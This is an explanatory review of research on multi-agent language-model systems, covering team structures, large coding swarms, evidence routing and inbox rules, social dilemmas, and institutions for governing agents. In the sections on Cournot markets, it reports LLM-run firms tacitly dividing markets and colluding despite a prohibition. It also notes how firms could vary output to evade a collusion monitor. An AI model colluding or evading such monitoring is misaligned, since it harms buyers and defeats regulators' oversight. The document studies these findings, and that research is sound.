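*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results. Members of a decentralised team debate each other, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct contact between members.

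The table shows the percentage of tasks that each structure completed on five of the benchmarks:

| Task | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

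Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read the news while another reads a company's official filings and a third looks at its operations. The orchestrator then combines what they find. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made one type of wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting it. A centralised team spent its effort on messages about this simple job, assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see.

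The structures also differed in how much work they took:

| | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 285% | 263% | 515% |
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |

Overhead is the number of extra turns a team takes compared with a single agent. Kim and colleagues set the same limit on reasoning for every structure, but centralised teams still used about three times as many tokens per success.

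The figure of 17.2 for independent teams estimates, from the agents' working records, how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that these teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents. On average they failed 63% of tasks, 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53%. An orchestrator that checks results seems to catch some errors, since centralised teams overlooked something already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. Hybrid teams had the most coordination problems, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

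Kim and colleagues conclude that a team rarely helps once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. This rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task on two of the benchmarks, but their stricter checks did not clearly support the term for such a ceiling in their statistical model. A team can also do worse when a single agent's success rate is below 45%. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded 34% of the time and a centralised team 28%.

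### Would more attempts have done as well?

Taking a majority vote among agents' separate answers requires less computation than having the agents work together. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies to compare teams with repeated attempts by one agent. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten an agent that answered once, the lead disappeared when the single agent could answer several times.

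One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how this happens. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. Five agents that debated did better, at 71.5%, but a vote among their answers before the debate did better still, at 74.7%. On Fan and colleagues' measure of collaboration gain, the debate therefore scores at most 71.5 ÷ 74.7 ≈ 0.96.

Debate is also expensive, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and answers make up a share *r* of the tokens in an ordinary call, the debate costs as much as this number of separate answers:

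*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the question, *r* is ½ and *k* is 10 + 10 = 20, so a fair comparison for this debate is a vote among 20 answers.

Discussion can even make a team worse. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *c*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *w*. If a share *p* of the agents are right, the share changes by (1 − *p*)*c* − *pw*, which is negative whenever

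*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *w*)

With *c* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A round of discussion raises one team's accuracy from 60% to 66% but lowers another's from 80% to 78%. This could produce a ceiling like the one Kim and colleagues propose. The formula assumes that the two probabilities stay the same however many agents are right, which is doubtful given how strongly models follow a majority.

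*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) likewise argues that much of the disagreement about teams comes from unequal budgets, and that the useful question is when dividing the work is worthwhile. If every agent starts with the same information, messages cannot add evidence and can only make the agents think longer, which one agent can do alone. A team should therefore help most when a job is too large for one agent's input, or when different agents hold different parts of the evidence.

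### Large coding teams

A software project can easily become too large for one agent. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, tried to organise hundreds of agents early in 2026. At first all agents had equal status and picked their tasks from a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task, so that no two agents took the same one. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three would have.

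Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents kept to small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems.

Separate roles worked better. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker finished one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Cursor also created an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it caused more bottlenecks than it removed. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Lin notes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected it to have flaws.

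The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a test later in the year, in which Cursor had an old and a new version of its system rebuild SQLite, a database program, from the 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old version ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes in two hours, while the new one stayed below 1,000. A typical problem was that two planners, unaware of each other, designed the same component in different ways. In the new version, agents recorded design decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolved conflicts. Every configuration of the new version eventually passed all the tests. In one configuration, the new version needed 9,908 lines of code, compared with 64,305 for the old version.

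The comparison can't show how much the shared documents contributed, because Cursor changed many things at once. For example, it wrote its own software to store the code because the agents submitted up to 1,000 changes a second.

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reports that 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into a form computers can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the compiler can build the Linux operating system. Teaching slides from UT Austin note that its output was less efficient than a standard compiler's with optimisations turned off, and that a single unfinished component can hold up all 16 agents.

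Commercial tools mostly use some form of hierarchy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists Kimi's Agent Swarm as one orchestrator with a pool of workers, and OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as systems in which agents can start other agents below them. The developers' accounts are good evidence that large teams can finish large projects, but much weaker evidence that these structures are best, because none compares several structures, or a team with a single agent, at equal cost.

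### Getting the evidence to the agent that decides

Agents that hold different evidence have something to tell one another, but they may not use it well. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, agents that each held part of the evidence debated a four-option question and did worse than random guessing.

In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) examined where such teams go wrong. "Institution" here means the rules for who sees what, which reports count as evidence and how the deciding agent receives them. The main task has 12 possible answers, A to L, and 16 clue cards. One card might rule out K and E, for example. Neither a single card nor all the cards held by one worker are enough to identify the answer.

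Each worker copies its cards into a fixed format. Software checks every copy against the card the worker saw and puts the valid ones in a public table, from which a final agent picks the answer. Han varied how many cards the workers received:

| Workers and cards | Decisive clues in the table | Runs in which the table left one answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
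| 3 workers, 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 workers, 4 cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With three workers, the same card could go to more than one of them, so some clues were always missing, whereas with four, each of the 16 cards went to exactly one worker. The final agent's accuracy followed almost directly from what was in the table. When the table never narrowed the candidates to one, the agent was right about as often as if it had guessed among four remaining candidates.

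With complete routing, a team running on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 58 percentage points. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and more of them usually make it more capable.) Both made five model calls, but the larger model worked from partial views of the cards, without the routing or the table, so it lacked clues it needed to deduce the answer. Han therefore doesn't conclude that small models beat large ones, and the 70-billion-parameter model might well solve the puzzle if it had all 16 cards in one prompt.

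Complete routing is not enough if some reports are false. In a version with invalid records in the common pool, accuracy was 100% when software checked the records and 0% when the model only reasoned about the pool repeatedly. In another version, several reports repeated the same misleading clue. The small model with checked records beat the large model by 68 points, because voting and debate counted repetition as support. The check has to cover the content, because a false record can be perfectly formatted. Checking records against their source raised accuracy by 50 points compared with checking only their format.

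A rule about evidence can matter as much when the agents are simple programs. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) simulated a mining settlement where a tribunal had to explain why parts of the mine had collapsed. In 107 cases of sabotage, the tribunal blamed an innocent party 44 times. When the records were changed to keep the previous reading alongside each new one, the tribunal could see that an alarm had jumped overnight and look more closely. False accusations fell to 4, and correct findings rose from 35 to 75.

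Classifications of team failure try to identify which part of a team needs repair. Mert Cemri and colleagues' 2025 list, which Kim and colleagues built on, has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification of the task, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Han instead follows a piece of information from the agent that first sees it to the final decision:

| Place of failure | What goes wrong | What Han found |
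|---|---|---|
| Access and routing | Evidence never reaches the agent that decides | Complete routing solved the clue-card task |
| Admission | False or repeated reports count as evidence | Checking reports against their source helped greatly |
| Maintenance | The shared record goes out of date | Keeping it current helped clearly with only one of three models |
| Action | The deciding agent cannot use the evidence in the form it receives | A plain ordered list worked better than a more elaborate layout |

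Han's classification is more useful for choosing a remedy, because each place needs a different change and a builder can test them separately.

### When the better structure stops helping

Han broke each structure to see whether its advantage would disappear. It usually did when the signal a rule relied on carried no information, for example when agents' public credentials no longer showed what they knew. Sanctions also had no effect when nobody could check for violations.

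The advantage also shrinks when a model can do the institution's work itself. In three tasks with ten runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from Han's institutions because it could work out the same information from the raw records. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gained something, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot. Trained software can also replace a hand-built rule. On questions that require facts from several passages, a method that followed links between names found 13.5 percentage points more of the relevant passages than a keyword search. A trained ranking model found another 7 points.

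Better evidence doesn't always lead to better answers. The link-following method improved answers by 8 points over keyword search, but with so few questions the true effect could be anywhere from −14 to +30 points. When Han gave the final agent the same passages in two layouts, it scored 7 points higher with an ordered list than with the structured layout meant to help it.

All of Han's main tasks are artificial, and most current models are stronger than the 8-billion-parameter one. A builder should therefore expect less benefit from structures that do a model's reasoning for it, such as sorting current facts from outdated ones. Structures that deliver missing information should stay useful for longer, because even a stronger agent can't use information it hasn't received.

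### How much an agent can read

An agent may also miss information that somebody did send. In most systems, messages enter a model's input in order of arrival, and the oldest drop out when it is full. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, studied an alternative in which messages wait in an inbox until the agent's own rules select them. They compared two sets of rules:

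- **Reading:** in order of arrival, in batches, by folder, newest first, messages with a deposit first, closest match to the agent's interests, or the model's own choice from one line per message.
- **Memory:** forget the oldest messages, summarise older ones, keep whole conversations, let the model choose which conversations to keep, or keep a list of promises.

In one test, an agent organised up to 20 meetings at once, each with five invitees. After two rounds of replies, it had to propose new times for one of the meetings. With 20 meetings and a limited memory, the results were:

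| Memory rule | Proposals that repeated rejected times |
|---|---|
| Forget the oldest messages | 97% |
| Keep whole conversations | 80% |
| Let the model choose conversations | 58% |
| Keep everything, with no limit | About 11% |

Forgetting by age does so badly because it removes the early refusals from every negotiation. Keeping whole conversations preserves some negotiations completely and loses the rest. If the memory had room for four of the 20 negotiations, we would expect a repeat rate of about 0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 97% ≈ 80%, which is what Sreedhar and colleagues found. Keeping everything took 10.5 times as many tokens as retrieving only the right conversation. With only two meetings, all the rules did about equally well.

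The best form of memory also depends on the agent's role. An agent that receives invitations must avoid promising the same hour twice, but its promises are scattered over many conversations. Even when it could see all its earlier replies, it offered an hour it had already promised in 60% to 69% of cases. With 20 invitations, a short list of its promises reduced this to 28%. The list helped by putting the few relevant facts in one place, much like Han's public table.

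### Paying to be read

Sreedhar and colleagues then simulated societies of 1,000 to 16,000 agents under heavy spam. A requester had to find ten of the 24 agents that shared its interest. Senders could attach a deposit, which they got back if the recipient read and answered the message. When recipients read messages with deposits first, and the requester had a directory or a similar way to find the right agents, its request reached about 60% of the 24 at every society size. The requester formed its group in roughly half the societies.

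Agents that read messages in order of arrival found nobody, but only because Sreedhar and colleagues had set the amount of spam high enough to guarantee this. The size of the society made little difference because each agent received a similar number of messages in every society. To save computing, agents in identical situations shared a single response from the model, so the largest runs did not involve 16,000 separate decisions.

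Deposits stop working if spammers pay them too. A spammer that matched the deposit cancelled its effect, and one that paid double kept genuine requests from being read at all. Deposits also help less when an agent can read only a few messages. In a test with 32 messages, the important one and eight others carried deposits. An agent that could read 16 always found the important message by reading those with deposits first. With only four reads, every rule based on deposits, age or similarity found it less than half the time. When the model chose what to read, it found the message in 77% of cases, but used almost five times as many tokens as going straight to the right message.

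One agent's reading rule affects others when requests have to pass through several agents. On a real email network of 1,005 people, Sreedhar and colleagues let only half the agents give priority to deposits. Requests sent directly still found 42% as many suitable agents as when all agents did so, but forwarded requests found only 5% as many. A forwarded request took 3.7 steps on average, and if each recipient has an even chance of reading it, the chance that it gets through is about 0.5<sup>3.7</sup>, or 8%. A team that relies on long chains of messages therefore needs nearly all its members to have good reading rules.

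### Matching the structure to the job

The table gives the structure with the best support for each kind of job, and the main reason for doubt:

| Job | Structure | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Each step depends on the last | One agent | The large losses for teams come from one game |
| Several inquiries that can run side by side | Orchestrator and workers, or debate | Only financial analysis showed a large gain |
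| A short question, with the same information for all | Separate answers and a vote | Copies of a model share errors |
| A project too large for one agent to read | Planners and workers | Nobody has compared it with other structures at equal cost |
| Evidence split among agents | Complete routing to a checked table | Strong models may not need the table |
| More messages than an agent can read | An inbox with rules suited to the role | Spammers may pay for priority |

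Dochkina recommends dropping hierarchy, which still seems to conflict with the little progress Cursor's team made without one. But Cursor's flat team did not use Sequential, the protocol that won in Dochkina's study. Cursor's agents worked in parallel and chose tasks by checking what the others were doing at the time, whereas under Sequential each agent starts only after its predecessors have finished. Sequential would be hard to use on a large project because the agents can't work in parallel and each one reads everything its predecessors wrote. In total, 16 agents would read 120 earlier contributions, and 256 agents would read 32,640.

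Kim and colleagues warn that, on a fixed token budget, teams of more than three or four agents have too little reasoning left for each member. Their budget averaged 4,800 tokens per task. Cursor ran hundreds of agents, and its cheapest SQLite run used 2.6 billion tokens. A large team can be the only way to finish a big project quickly, even if it can be a poor use of a small budget.

They also disagree about where to put the best model. In centralised teams searching the web, Kim and colleagues got better results from strong workers under a weak orchestrator than from the reverse. Cursor recommends a strong planner with cheaper workers. Its SQLite team cost $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as worker, compared with $5,153 when Opus did both jobs. But Composer scores about as well on benchmarks as Opus 4.7, so Cursor's result is a reason to look for cheaper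 workers but doesn't support using less capable ones.

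## What happens when the agents' interests conflict, and can institutions help?

Agents that share a goal may duplicate work or lose messages, but none of them gains by failing to do its part. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but if they all do, they end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

### Four players and a common pot

Suppose four agents have one unit each and can keep it or put it into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and all four share it equally, whether or not they contributed. An agent that contributes its unit gets back 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4 of it, so it loses 0.6 by contributing, whatever the others do.

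| Others who give | Payoff from giving | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

In this public goods game, each agent ends up with 1 if everyone keeps and 1.6 if everyone gives. But unlike the driving game, it has only one equilibrium, in which nobody gives, and predicting the others better doesn't help an agent escape it.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four dilemmas of this kind once each. Five of the models nearly always chose the selfish option, whether or not they reasoned at length first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. The prompts told the agents to maximise their own points, so the selfish choices mainly show that the models understood the game. But an agent that works for one owner may well have a similar instruction.

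### Hundreds of agents and their imitators

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied repeated dilemmas in much larger groups. They asked each model to write a strategy in ordinary language and then turn it into code. An owner can read the strategy before using it, and the code needs so little compute that hundreds of agents can play. For example, one selfish strategy by Claude Haiku 4.5 keeps its unit in the first two rounds and the last. In the other rounds, it sometimes gives its unit if at least two others gave in the previous round.

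Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, which puts the group first. The strategies played three games of 20 rounds each. The first was a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. In the second, a disaster struck unless half the group contributed to preventing it. In the third, the players harvested a resource that regrows. Players saw how many others had cooperated, but not which ones, and they could not communicate.

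The two instructions affected the models differently. In the public goods game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated in 68% of the situations tested and its selfish ones in 8%. The figures for GPT-5.4 Mini were almost the same, but those for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were 39% and 14%. Gemini's selfish strategies were also more likely to cooperate at the start, and groups made up entirely of them still did well, whereas groups with a majority of selfish GPT strategies earned almost the lowest total possible. But Gemini was not always the safest model, since even its collective strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare when 64 agents shared the resource.

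Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their agent. After each set of games, every user compared results with a random other user and copied that user's choice with probability

P(copy) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>)

Here *d* is how much better the other user did, on a scale where the best and worst possible results are 1 apart. A user who did 0.1 better was copied 52.5% of the time, and one who did 0.1 worse was copied 47.5%. This small difference accumulated over 2,000 generations. The table shows the outcome, with welfare measured from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

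| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% is no partial success, because a group of 64 in which nobody pays to prevent the disaster would score about 24%.

Larger groups did worse partly because the multiplier stayed at 2, so an agent got back half of each unit it gave in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Users who choose collective strategies also benefit less from one another in large groups. If half of all users choose such strategies, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of them and does well enough for others to copy, but a random group of 64 almost never does. The result therefore shows what imitation does when each agent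 has little influence on the outcome, as is normal for a resource with many users. It doesn't show that models become more selfish in larger groups.

### Shared resources

The earlier test of this kind was GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Groups of agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each month, five agents running on the same model privately decide how much to take, and the resource collapses permanently if less than 5 units remain (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*).

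Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to agents' inability to work out the long-term consequences of what they took. This differs from selfishness, because a selfish agent also loses when the fish run out. Later studies summarised in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) found that the outcome also depends on whether the group forms norms and how power is distributed.

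### Arrangements that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues also tested four arrangements under which a selfish agent can do best by cooperating.

When games are repeated, the same agents have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. In one game, two cooperators earn 2 points each per round, two defectors earn 1 each, and an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 3. An agent can expect to play five rounds on average, so steady cooperation is worth 10 points. If an agent defects from the start and its partner responds by defecting in every later round, it can expect 3 points from the first round and 4 from the rest, for a total of 7.

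Under reputation, agents change partners but see each new partner's recent record. Under mediation, agents can let a third party choose for them, and it may cooperate on their behalf only if everyone has delegated. Contracts add payments between the players. In the four-player game above, a contract could make anyone who keeps a unit pay 0.3 to each of the other three. A player who kept a unit would then gain 0.6 from keeping it but pay out 0.9 in total.

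The table gives average payoffs on a scale from universal selfishness (0%) to full cooperation (100%). The last column shows what happens when more successful models become more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 23% | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 32% | – |
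| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Competition between models worsened outcomes when there was no arrangement and greatly improved them when there was one. The imitation that ruined Willis and colleagues' large groups spreads whatever behaviour the rules reward, so it is not harmful in itself.

The weak result for reputation is more worrying for open populations, where strangers often know little else about each other. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these arrangements can sustain cooperation between perfectly rational players, though the simpler form of reputation can do so only in a weaker sense. In practice, the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Contracts and mediation worked better, but someone has to collect the payments or run the mediator.

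### How two firms divide a market

Cooperation between agents can also harm outsiders. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), language models ran two firms that could each make two products. Firm 1 made product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and firm 2 had the opposite costs. The price of each product was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total amount the firms produced.

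If both firms compete, each earns about $1,444 per round and both products sell for about $63. If each makes only its cheaper product, the price rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. The firms face a dilemma of their own, because either could earn more for a round by entering the other's market:

| | Firm 2 specialises | Firm 2 competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 specialises** | 1,800, 1,800 | 1,200, 2,000 |
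| **Firm 1 competes** | 2,000, 1,200 | 1,444, 1,444 |

In all ten runs reported for these costs, each firm ended up dominating the product it made more cheaply, although nobody told the agents to divide the market and they could not send each other messages. They saw past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes from round to round. A likely explanation is that each firm produces more of the product it makes more cheaply, its rival sees the price fall and cuts back, and both write down that profits have improved.

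### A prohibition against a public graph

In January 2026, *Institutional AI* compared three regimes in a market of this kind, with 90 runs for each. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. There were six pairs of firms, three of which combined different models while the rest used one model for both firms.

The first regime had no rules. In the second, every prompt included a prohibition on coordinating output, dividing markets and restricting production. It warned that somebody might be monitoring the firms but named no penalty, and it also told them to maximise their own profit.

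The third regime added a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them:

| State | How a firm gets there | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Active | At the start, or by recovering | None |
| Warning | Signs of collusion | A public notice |
| Fined | The signs persist | A fine of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 |
| Suspended | Prolonged coordination | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds |
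| Credited | Improvement after a fine | A short step on the way back to Active |

An ordinary program, not a language model, looked for four signals: the firms changing output in the same direction at once, their outputs staying nearly equal for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on a single product. A second program applied only the moves that the graph allowed and logged each one. Unlike the governors in an electronic institution, the programs did not check each decision before it took effect. Unless a firm was suspended, it could choose its own output and risk a fine. Every round, each firm read its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

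Some specialisation is normal, since a competing firm with these costs would put 64% of its output into its cheaper product. The researchers therefore measured how far each run exceeded the competitive level and sorted the runs into tiers from 0 to 4. With these costs, one firm putting more than about 84% of its output into one product would be enough to place a run in the highest tier, "severe".

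| | No rules | Prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

With the prohibition, severe collusion fell from 45 runs to 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prohibition seemed to help with Grok, but firms running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it. The graph reduced severe collusion to five runs and lowered the average tier for all six pairs.

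The fines were large enough to deter. A firm gains about $356 per round by dividing the market, and the lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. Under the usual condition, a fine deters when its size times the probability of detection exceeds the gain, so the lowest fine is enough if the firm expects to pay it at least 57% of the time. At the highest fine rate, 20% is enough. Many firms evidently had to be fined before they were deterred, because the program imposed 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

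### How far the result reaches

The experiment is good evidence that a penalty changes these models' behaviour where a prohibition alone does not. It is weaker evidence that buyers are better off. The tiers measure specialisation and market share, which the graph also monitors, and the notices told firms to diversify. If each firm made 30 units of each product, the price would be $70, as under full division, and each firm would earn $1,500, still more than by competing. This run would fall in the tier for no evidence of collusion. The signal for nearly equal outputs might catch it, but firms could vary their outputs slightly to avoid detection.

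The graph could also punish innocent firms. If a firm's costs for one product were $80, it could not compete with a rival that charged $70, and the rival would win the whole market through honest competition. A regulator that knows every firm's costs can allow for this, but a real one often has to estimate them. The program also had exact data on every quantity. Firms in a real market may hide their output or coordinate where the regulator cannot monitor them.

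The experiment had only two firms, so it did not test what happens with more. Three or more would probably find it harder to divide two products among themselves, but a regulator might also find it harder to tell who was coordinating with whom.

The researchers also have a stake in the outcome, because they set out the general framework in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, and presented the experiment as its empirical test. They chose the graph's fines and credits in pilot runs on the same market, then fixed them before the final runs. Fixing them prevented the researchers from picking the best result afterwards, but the experiment still compares a tuned institution with a single untuned prohibition. The graph also differed from the prohibition in two ways, by fining firms and by giving them regular feedback. A version with the feedback but no fines would show how much of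 the effect came from the fines.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives some support, having tested a different regulator in a market where two firms set prices. Its penalties depended on the estimated damage to buyers and eased as prices moved back towards the competitive level. Evidence from real markets is missing because, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes, firms have used language models for pricing too recently to produce large-scale public data. That paper also asks whether collusion survives when the firms' agents differ. In the Cournot experiment, mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones, but the agents in the mixed pairs differed only in their models.

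### When agents write the laws

The firms in the Cournot market had no say in the graph. If they had, they would have had good reason to abolish it, because buyers have no vote and each firm earns $356 more per round when the firms divide the market.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models in a version of GovSim where the members of a fishing community govern themselves. Five agents fished a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish per round to survive. The fish left in the lake doubled every round, up to the lake's capacity. Agents proposed laws as short programs, which could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Software tested each proposal and showed voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approved a law, it ran automatically every round.

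When the lake could hold 100 fish, and so supply 50 per round to agents who needed 35, the share of communities that lasted without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% with self-government. The difference is only suggestive, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Self-government hardly helped when the lake's capacity shrank to 56. The lake could then supply 28 fish per round, enough for four agents. Of the 40 communities that could make laws, one lasted without starvation, compared with none of the 40 that could not. Expelling one member early enough would have balanced supply and demand. Across all conditions, agents often proposed expulsions, but only 1.6% of these proposals passed when the preview named the agent to be expelled.

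The form of the ballot made a large difference. Rehm varied only when one law's expulsion would take effect. The law won 8% of votes when the preview named someone who would be expelled immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. Most voters still mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not missed it. Whoever designs the ballot therefore has considerable power over a self-governing population.

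Letting the agents reason at length raised survival to 27.5%, as did giving the community a treasury of 100 units. Longer reasoning led the agents to pass more expulsions. The treasury made expulsion mostly unnecessary because it could cover the shortfall of seven fish per round, which totals 84 over the game. Ten of the 11 successful communities with a treasury kept all five members. Letting one agent enact laws on its own raised survival to 15%, which is not clearly better than survival under voting.

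### Mechanisms that reward honesty

Some institutions don't need fines to deter lying, because participants gain nothing by it. Deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching people to jobs or schools, is the best-known example. Suppose job seekers A and B both prefer company X to company Y, and X prefers B. A applies to X, which holds the application without committing itself. When B applies too, X switches to B, and A applies to Y. If A had pretended to prefer Y, it would still have ended up at Y. With any number of job seekers and companies, no job seeker can gain by misreporting its preferences.

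Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested five matching procedures with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents on one side had to match with five on the other, and all of them knew each other's preferences. Under deferred acceptance, about 95% of agents reported their preferences truthfully, compared with about 55% of people in an earlier experiment with the same instructions. In a variant that gives applicants better matches but sometimes rewards lying, the figures were 87% for the models and 70% for people.

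The models often misreported under a procedure that makes each acceptance immediately final, where lying can help, so they were not simply honest. They also did not always recognise when honesty was best. Gemini agents typically reported truthfully only 70% to 90% of the time under another procedure, in which applicants in effect trade their priorities and lying never helps.

Hoshino and colleagues also let agents negotiate freely in up to 30 rounds of messages. A match is stable if no two agents would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while negotiation between randomly paired agents never did so in more than 60%. Agents that chose whom to approach sometimes did as well as deferred acceptance, but usually did worse. The agents received their preferences as a finished list, so the experiment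 didn't test whether an agent can find out what its owner wants.

### Proposals for the whole internet

Some writers want institutions that would cover agents across the internet. These are proposals, and nobody has tested them on that scale.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a catch. They argue that well-behaved agents may likewise lose out to others, and that shaping the conditions under which agents interact deserves as much investment as training each model to behave well. The results on imitation support their worry, but the essay doesn't show which institutions would work.

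A more specific proposal from Google DeepMind, on which *Institutional AI* builds, combines the permanent identities discussed earlier with tamper-resistant records of what agents do and contracts that software can check.

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) goes furthest, proposing 16 institutions that include courts, lawmaking and the education of new members. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that every lasting society has to secure resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together and preserve its values, and Ruan divides each of these functions into four to get the 16 institutions. Ruan also checked 64 more detailed functions against public evidence about Moltbook and OpenClaw, and found at most 19% in place, mostly technical infrastructure. Ruan recommends building the rest early, before habits become difficult to change.

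The 19% measures how closely these systems match Parsons's scheme, not whether a society of agents needs all 16 institutions. A more serious objection, which Ruan, who works at the NetX Foundation, concedes, is that Parsons assumed societies tend to hold together, while some agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get round. Ruan replies that the scheme specifies what to build and doesn't predict that agents will comply, so enforcement has to withstand deliberate attack. Enforcement was easy in the Cournot experiment because the researchers' software ran the market and could deduct fines directly from profits, but no single operator has that control across the internet.
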